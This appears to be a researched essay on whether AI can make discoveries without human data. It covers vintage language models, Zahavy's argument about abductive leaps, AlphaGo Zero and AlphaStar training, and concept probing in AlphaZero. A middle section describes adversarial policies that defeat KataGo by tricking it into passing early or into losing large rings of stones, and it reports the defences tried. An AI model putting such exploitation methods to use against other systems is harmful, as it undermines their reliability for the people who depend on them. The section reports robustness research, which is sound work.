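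*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions such as telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) instead rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. This makes it harder for a model to recite an answer from memory, but the answer may still be in its training data, and the model may recognise the puzzle.

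Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one of these models, TypewriterLM, and in *A Language Model from 1913* they compared it with others on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. The table includes a modern model, Qwen3-4B, for comparison. GPT-1900 comes from Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis.

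| Model | Parameters | Training text | Easy science questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion tokens, before 1900 | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913 | 43% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, before 1931 | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | modern text, up to 2025 | 77% |

Hla, an independent researcher, wanted a model trained on text from before 1900 to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described phenomena that physicists could already observe at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model reportedly once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its answers failed, and it often repeated the wording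 of old books with no sign of understanding how the phenomena were related. Even the good answer may be less impressive than it looks, because Newton had proposed that light consists of particles, and the model's training text could have included that idea.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested a series of vintage models on programming in Python, a more modest task but one that no author in 1930 could have described. They showed the models a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few problems, always with a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign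 that the model understands inverse functions. Models trained on the web, which is full of code, did far better, but the vintage models improved slowly as they grew.

To keep later knowledge out of TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues stripped library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from the old texts. When they taught the model to answer questions, they accepted an example answer only if its words came from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They then measured the probabilities that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Vintage models gave lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, whereas a modern model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. This is good evidence that the cutoffs work fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the models can discover anything.

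We can't conclude from these models' failures whether imitation can produce a theory like Einstein's, because the models are much too small. In April 2026, Talkie's makers were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. They also estimated they could find enough old text to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Nobody expected ChatGPT to discover new physics in 2022, even though its training data included text about general relativity.

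Old text also makes poor training data. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software has to transcribe every page from a scan. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional transcription software achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained with the same amount of computation on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription tools are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts.

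Poor scans do not seem to explain everything. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. Talkie performed about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of that gap. The subjects of the old books may explain part of the rest, and they matter a lot for a test of physics. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from a collection of books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13% from a collection of Royal Society scientific papers. Talkie and TypewriterLM were also trained mainly on English text, while Einstein published his early work in German.

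If a vintage model did succeed, there would be good reason to suspect that modern information had leaked into its training. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, yet one version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 writes that the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later stages of training added more modern influence, because a current Claude model graded Talkie's answers. After this process, an earlier version of Talkie answered in listicles. If such a model wrote down the equations of general relativity, it would be sensible to check whether its training text included them in a modern addition, such as an editor's footnote.

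In 1907, Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and he published it soon afterwards. A model that had read all the physics up to the 1911 cutoff would therefore start with his main insight and only need to find the equations. Hla's cutoff avoids this problem, but his prompt included Einstein's thought experiment about a lift.

### Zahavy's argument about the jump

For Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, that insight is the very thing that language models cannot supply. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses a distinction between three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

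- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain makes the street wet, and it is raining, so the street will be wet.
- Induction finds a rule in many cases. The street has been wet after every shower so far, so rain makes streets wet.
- Abduction finds an explanation for a surprising result. The street is wet this morning, so it probably rained in the night, unless a street cleaner came past.

Zahavy thinks that AI has mastered induction and is rapidly getting better at deduction, the only form of inference that guarantees a true conclusion. But he thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new scientific principles.

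He chose general relativity as his example because there was so little data to suggest it. Newton's theory was extremely accurate. The best-known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it starts from premises and Einstein was missing one.

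Einstein imagined that someone falling off a roof would feel no gravity on the way down. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, who would see every object drop to the floor at the same rate, just as on Earth. From these thought experiments, he concluded that being in the accelerating box was physically equivalent to being at rest in Earth's gravity. Zahavy believes Einstein could do this because he had a bodily sense of falling and being pushed, whereas a language model has only words. Zahavy proposes giving an agent a world model it can control, so that the agent could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens.

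Zahavy is more optimistic about the rest of Einstein's work. He thinks a model that searched the literature for contradictions could plausibly have noticed that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, a modern model could also plausibly derive the final equations of general relativity, and it might save time. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but dropped them because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields. Einstein needed two more years to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks current systems could, in principle, find such an error by trying different subsets of the assumptions.

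### Is the jump out of reach?

"Structurally incapable" is a strong claim to rest on one historical case. Almost no physicist has made a jump like Einstein's either, and many important discoveries began with data that plainly didn't fit existing theory. Zahavy also cites work by Mullainathan and his colleagues as evidence that models rely on shortcuts. But a model that is trained on many Newtonian orbits and doesn't learn Newton's law has failed at induction, which Zahavy says AI has mastered. The failure may be due more to how people trained that model than to a missing third kind of inference.

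The data available in 1907 also gave more reason to look beyond Newton's theory than Zahavy allows. Newton's theory uses mass in two ways, as resistance to a push and as the thing that gravity acts on. Nothing in the theory explains why the two should be equal, yet experiments had shown that they agreed to about one part in a billion. A learner that only minimizes prediction errors would have no reason to investigate this agreement, since the predictions were already accurate, but one that penalizes unexplained coincidences would.

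Zahavy considers a related objection, that Einstein was looking for a simpler theory. He replies that a system seeking simplicity might have preferred to keep Newton's theory and posit the planet Vulcan, because curved geometry made the theory more complicated before it made it simpler. This difficulty is real, but it depends on how long a system pursues a theory that is getting more complicated and on what the system optimises, and developers can change both. According to 张, Mullainathan suggests one such change, that researchers also judge an AI system's theories by how simple they are and how much they explain.

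More ordinary kinds of abduction already seem to be within reach. Zahavy himself writes that ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five pairs of grids, require an abductive leap. Current language models do very well on such puzzles. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) reports that OpenAI's model can research open problems in history from start to finish and form its own hypotheses. An AI system has also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls the disproof a genuine conceptual advance, although it combined ideas from the existing literature.

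Zahavy could fairly reply that none of this is new physics, and he says his proposed remedy is meant for the physical sciences. Developers have also trained today's strongest models with a lot of reinforcement learning, so successes like these cannot show what imitation achieves on its own. They are still evidence against the broader claim that language models cannot form explanatory hypotheses.

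It is harder to say whether the jump requires a body. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. That is evidence about Einstein, but another thinker might reach the same idea in a different way. People have written countless descriptions of falls, lifts and lurching carriages, and the thought experiment fits in a short paragraph. A language model gets this information second-hand. Training a large vintage model on clean text from before 1907 would be a good way to test whether that is enough.

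General relativity also fits poorly with Silver and Sutton's argument that discovery requires new experience. Einstein only imagined the accelerating box, and the key observation, that all bodies fall at the same rate, had been in the written record since Galileo. Einstein needed observations mainly to detect his errors. His 1913 equations failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and in November 1915 he found equations that did.

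## What happened when programs learned with no human examples?

Researchers can test the value of human data much more cleanly in Go than in physics, because they can train one program on human games and another without them, then have the two play each other. DeepMind's results from these tests are the best evidence for learning from scratch.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation.

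### AlphaGo's human teachers

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned. Its policy network, which suggests moves worth considering, first trained on 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play, and beat the original in more than 80% of games. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from any position.

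The value network learned poorly from human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. The team therefore trained it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game. But for suggesting moves during AlphaGo's search, the network trained to imitate people worked better than the copy improved through self-play, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

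AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. It has a single network that starts with random settings. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an expected result v, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. Training repeats these steps:

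1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows promising moves until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its average evaluation of every move along the way.
2. It counts how often the simulations tried each move from the current position. These counts give a new set of move probabilities, π (pi), which is usually better than p.
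3. It chooses its move using π and carries on until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best, it takes over and generates the next games.

In each simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score:

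```
score  =  Q  +  k · p · √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)
```

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, and k is a constant that controls how widely the program explores. The second part is larger for moves that the network rates highly, but it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. A search therefore begins with the moves the network rates highly and shifts towards whichever moves have the highest Q.

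Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the simulations reveal that the first move soon loses a large group. Of the 1,600 simulations, 320 end up trying the first move, 1,120 the second and 160 the third. With the temperature at 1, π is then 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The network learns from this by reducing the following quantity:

```
loss  =  (z − v)²  −  πᵀ log p  +  c‖θ‖²
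```

If the network expected a result of 0.4 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. The second term multiplies each move's π by the logarithm of its p, adds up the results and reverses the sign. It comes to 1.18 in the example and would fall to 0.80 if p matched π exactly. The last term discourages memorising by adding a small penalty on the size of the network's weights, θ.

The middle term has the same form as the penalty in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates the results of its own search instead of people. This works because searching makes the program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Improving the network also improves the search, so the network always has a stronger player to copy, whereas a collection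 of human games stays at the same level.

### How much did leaving out human games help?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

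The 100–0 score makes the case look stronger than it is, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same games, the new one was about 1,200 Elo points stronger. A player with that lead should win about 999 games in 1,000, so the new design alone could explain the score.

For a fairer comparison, they also trained a second network with the same design on human games from KGS, using the human player's move in place of π. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

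| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but it played Go worse than AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play and was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately. This second comparison is less fair, because the researchers gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, to keep the network from memorising.

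This shows that copying people and winning are different goals, but not that human data does lasting harm. The human games came from amateurs, and the network that learned from them never practised against itself. A network that learned from human games and then played against itself might have done much better.

A comparison with AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing the effect of human examples. Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost 89–11 to Zero, which suggests that the human start may have held it back. However, Master also used hand-designed features and judged positions partly by playing out fast, rough games to the end. Any of these differences could have contributed to the defeat.

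Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the results to suggest that reinforcement learning systems can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. That is a fair reading of the results for Go.

AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. After three hours it chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had the basics of keeping groups alive and claiming territory. Ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred some variations nobody had known.

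### Why it worked in board games

DeepMind next applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Earlier strong programs for these games had relied on rules of thumb that people wrote for each game. The new program, AlphaZero, beat the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, as well as the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the same design learned all three games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

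AlphaGo Zero still received some human knowledge. Its programmers gave it the complete rules, a way of scoring finished games and a network shaped to fit the grid. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not affect the game.

The rules matter so much because they provide a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero can use them to calculate exactly what the board will look like after any move. At about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, its three days of training involved roughly a trillion simulations. No chemist could run that many real experiments, and a program trained on a simulator with small mistakes would learn to win a slightly different game. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the course of a game for itself, but it still needed an environment to practise in.

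A game of Go also has a clear winner, and self-play gives the program an opponent of equal strength. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and can't tell which moves were better. Two beginners will each win about half the time, and as they improve, each becomes a harder opponent for the other.

### Why AlphaStar learned from people

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. It too has exact rules, a fast simulator and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself. Yet DeepMind's program AlphaStar began by learning from human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Silver was one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

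A StarCraft player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 in Go, and a game lasts thousands of steps. Players also can't see everything their opponents are doing, which makes it hard to search ahead. AlphaStar therefore learned without tree search, which AlphaGo Zero had used to find stronger moves for its network to copy.

The main difficulty is discovering new strategies. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground troops. If it builds aircraft, it will do worse at first, because it has never learned to use them. To find out that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and fly them well, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. It is extremely unlikely to do this by accident. Practising against itself doesn't help much, because its opponent hasn't learned to use aircraft either.

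AlphaStar avoided this problem by learning from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. After imitation alone, it ranked above 84% of human players. It then improved through 44 days of reinforcement learning, still guided by human data. Training penalized it for playing too differently from people, and in some games gave it extra reward for following the order in which a human player had constructed buildings and units. The final program ranked above 99.8% of human players.

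Vinyals and colleagues also measured what each use of human data contributed, on an Elo scale where a program that does nothing scores 0:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

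The program trained with no human data was weaker than the game's own "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418. Starting from imitation helped a great deal, and reinforcement learning then improved the program far more with the penalty than without it. People supplied strategies worth exploring throughout training, much as they had supplied AlphaGo with a varied set of moves.

These experiments show that clear rules and an opponent to play against are not enough to make learning from scratch practical. The program also has to be able to find better strategies by chance. The experiments were small, with one map and limited training, so they don't prove that a program could never learn StarCraft from scratch.

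Self-play can also cycle through strategies without getting better overall, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who learns to beat rock becomes vulnerable to scissors. AlphaStar's designers therefore trained it in a league of almost 900 players, including current programs and saved copies of earlier ones. Some were "exploiters", which trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main programs.

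### The ring that Go programs can't see

AlphaGo Zero had no exploiters to train against. In theory, it might not need them, because idealised versions of self-play settle on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether this holds in practice by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, but with some extra features that people designed.

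Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random settings and had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position. It would have lost nearly every game at first, so they began by training it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all, and they easily blocked it with an extra rule. They then trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

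The second adversary found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. But the adversary otherwise plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs.

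People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Pelrine won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should let a professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

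### Why the weakness is hard to remove

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. This soon stopped the original adversary, but with further training the adversary found a new version of the trick. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, which examined 65,536 positions per move:

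| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings (KataGo network from May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder and meant they required more computation. For example, one adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, each defence failed against some new version of the ring, even though people can barely tell the versions apart and find them all about equally easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones needlessly. It won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, at 512 positions per move.

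KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network was the cause, because it might judge groups from small areas of the board. The failure of the vision transformer, which works differently, makes this less likely. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. If a program doesn't recognize that a ring is in danger, it won't attack its opponent's rings either. Its opponent is a copy with the same weakness, so neither learns from the mistake. AlphaGo Zero's training adds random noise so that the program sometimes considers moves it would otherwise ignore, but an occasional odd move is unlikely to develop into a plan that takes dozens of moves.

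Human games would probably have contained few examples of the trick. It fails against any amateur who sees it coming, so people have little reason to play it. Enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo since 2019, apparently without finding the weakness. The program that found it had learned without any human games, by playing against an opponent that was not a copy of itself. This suggests that KataGo's weakness came more from a lack of varied opponents than from a lack of human examples.

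An amateur learns what makes a group safe and can apply that idea to a ring of any shape, but KataGo practised on many rings and still failed on new ones. It can be far better than any human at Go overall without having learned a principle that beginners pick up quickly. Nobody would have discovered this weakness from its results against professionals.

Other researchers have since looked for similar failures outside Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train a new adversary each time it searches for situations where a program fails. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-taught programs in simplified poker and other small games by letting an adversary remove some of their legal moves. The programs performed poorly, and further training didn't fix the problem. Because no Go player can remove an opponent's moves, this experiment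 mostly shows that the programs adapt poorly when the game changes, not that they have missed a strategy within the original game.

Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest training against a wider range of opponents, as AlphaStar did. This might work, since a program can learn to resist any particular attack with fairly little computation. In the nine rounds of training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

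## Do self-taught systems form concepts that people lack?

KataGo lacks a concept that human beginners have, but self-taught programs could also form concepts that no person has. Researchers have looked for such concepts mainly in chess, because people have written about it for centuries and AlphaZero learned it without human games.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked how many human concepts AlphaZero had found for itself. They defined a concept as any rule that gives each chess position a number, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these rules themselves and took many others from the chess program Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for ideas like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

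To look for a concept, they used a linear probe. As AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

```
estimate of the concept  =  w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + b
```

The z's are the activations. McGrath and colleagues left the network unchanged and adjusted only the weights w and the constant b, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, until the estimates were as close as possible to the true values. They then tested the probe on new positions, with a score of 1 being perfect and 0 no better than guessing. The probe has to be this simple because a more powerful one could itself compute the concept from the position, even if the network had never represented it.

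Before training, most probes scored poorly. Many scores rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By the end, probes could detect fairly accurately whether a player was in check, could capture the opponent's queen or faced checkmate on the next move. In the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards.

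McGrath and colleagues also measured how closely AlphaZero's own evaluations followed each concept, and when its openings changed:

| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | Evaluations start to follow material, the total value of each side's pieces |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves replace near-random ones |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility count for much more |
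| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces settle close to those in chess books |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, noticed the same order when he studied games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen these measurements. The version from step 16,000 lost because it misjudged material, the version from step 32,000 underestimated attacks on its king, and the version from step 128,000 was better at identifying which attacks would work.

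This is good evidence that some human chess concepts come from the game rather than human culture, since a program with no access to that culture also arrived at them. The method has two weaknesses. A high score shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations, but the network might not use that concept, or might use something else that usually accompanies it. More importantly for alien concepts, a probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

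AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from human ones. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more alternatives over time. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and then narrowed them down. Converted into a number of equally likely moves, the paper's measure of variety rose from 1.3 to about 3.7 for people by the end of the twentieth century, and fell from 20 to about 7 for AlphaZero. The last figure probably overstates the variety in AlphaZero's preferred moves, because its training games include deliberate randomness.

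Two separately trained copies of the same program can learn to play differently where the game doesn't force a choice. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black can reply with a pawn move or with a knight move called the Berlin Defence. Grandmasters long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it. In two of four training runs, the program gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%. In the other two, it gave nearly as much to the pawn move.

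### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the concepts that a probe would miss. They worked without human labels:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and collected positions where the two disagreed about the best move. These positions are likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late.
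2. In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's activations along both kinds of line.
3. They then searched for a list of weights, the concept vector v, that gives the preferred line a higher total than the rejected ones at every step, while using as few activations as possible.

```
minimise  |v₁| + |v₂| + …   such that   v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected)   at every step
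```

For example, if AlphaZero chose a line because it made the rooks more active, a vector that tracks rook activity would satisfy the condition. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produces many vectors, most of them useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final program in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of those examples, and tested it on the rest. Training on a real concept's examples should help this student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

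The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector from each set of patterns, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

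The researchers then tried to teach the remaining concepts to people. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the four volunteers as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best players. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but with no explanation in words, before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

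| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal article prints the last score as 7 out of 15, but the percentages in both versions fit 7 out of 16.)

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because it would have to be at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average. Even so, the gain would be hard to explain by luck alone.

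The cause of the improvement is less clear. No control group studied random AlphaZero positions instead, so the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players this strong already search for unobvious ideas. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance. However, the scores could understate the learning, since the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something more familiar.

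One of the concepts involves a trick that players already know, used for a reason they missed. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one line White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

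Every ingredient there is familiar, so one could call it a new combination rather than a new concept. Schut and colleagues allow for this by counting new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats an idea as relevant. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches readily from one side of the board to the other. People, by contrast, learn rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early.

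The study therefore supports a modest claim, that AlphaZero had useful ideas that strong players seldom used. The novelty filter can't show that players lacked these ideas, because it only compares games. A grandmaster might know an idea well but avoid it in a timed game against a human. The study also could not have found a concept that is impossible to teach, because the first filter would have removed it.

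### What Go players learned from the machines

Go provides evidence from a whole profession. After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much professional Go players improved. The study used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A professional's move scores 95 out of 100 if it would win 55% of the time and KataGo's best move would win 60%. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017.

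Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their database. Players began making this move sooner after the programs arrived. Before then, such novel moves scored about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by 1.1, which nearly closed the gap.

Players must have learned something more general than a list of moves. Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had just memorised what the programs did. When the researchers removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest still showed the improvement. So did moves made right after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Quality also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games had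 reached a sequence nobody had played before.

However, KataGo's evaluations are biased toward players who have adopted the moves it rates highly, even if some of those ratings are wrong. The timing alone also can't prove that the programs caused the change.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found much less upheaval. He analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on the first two moves, and found that AI had disrupted play only modestly and briefly. The two results are compatible, since Shin and colleagues looked at the first 60 moves. They suggest that people had already found good ways to start a game over centuries of play, so Ke Jie was too harsh on his predecessors, at least about the opening. They also suggest that players had more to learn from the programs about the moves that follow.

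The programs may since have made players more alike. *How AI changed the way Go players think*, published by Digital Watch, reports that professionals now train daily with programs like KataGo and copy their moves. It also reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because a study by Shin and colleagues found a similar rate of agreement in data mostly from before such programs existed.

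### Do capable learners converge?

AlphaZero's rediscovery of piece values is what one would expect if the world itself pushes learners towards certain concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict what it will do to a piston. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that, as with the gas, only a small summary of most systems matters at a distance, that these summaries are the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

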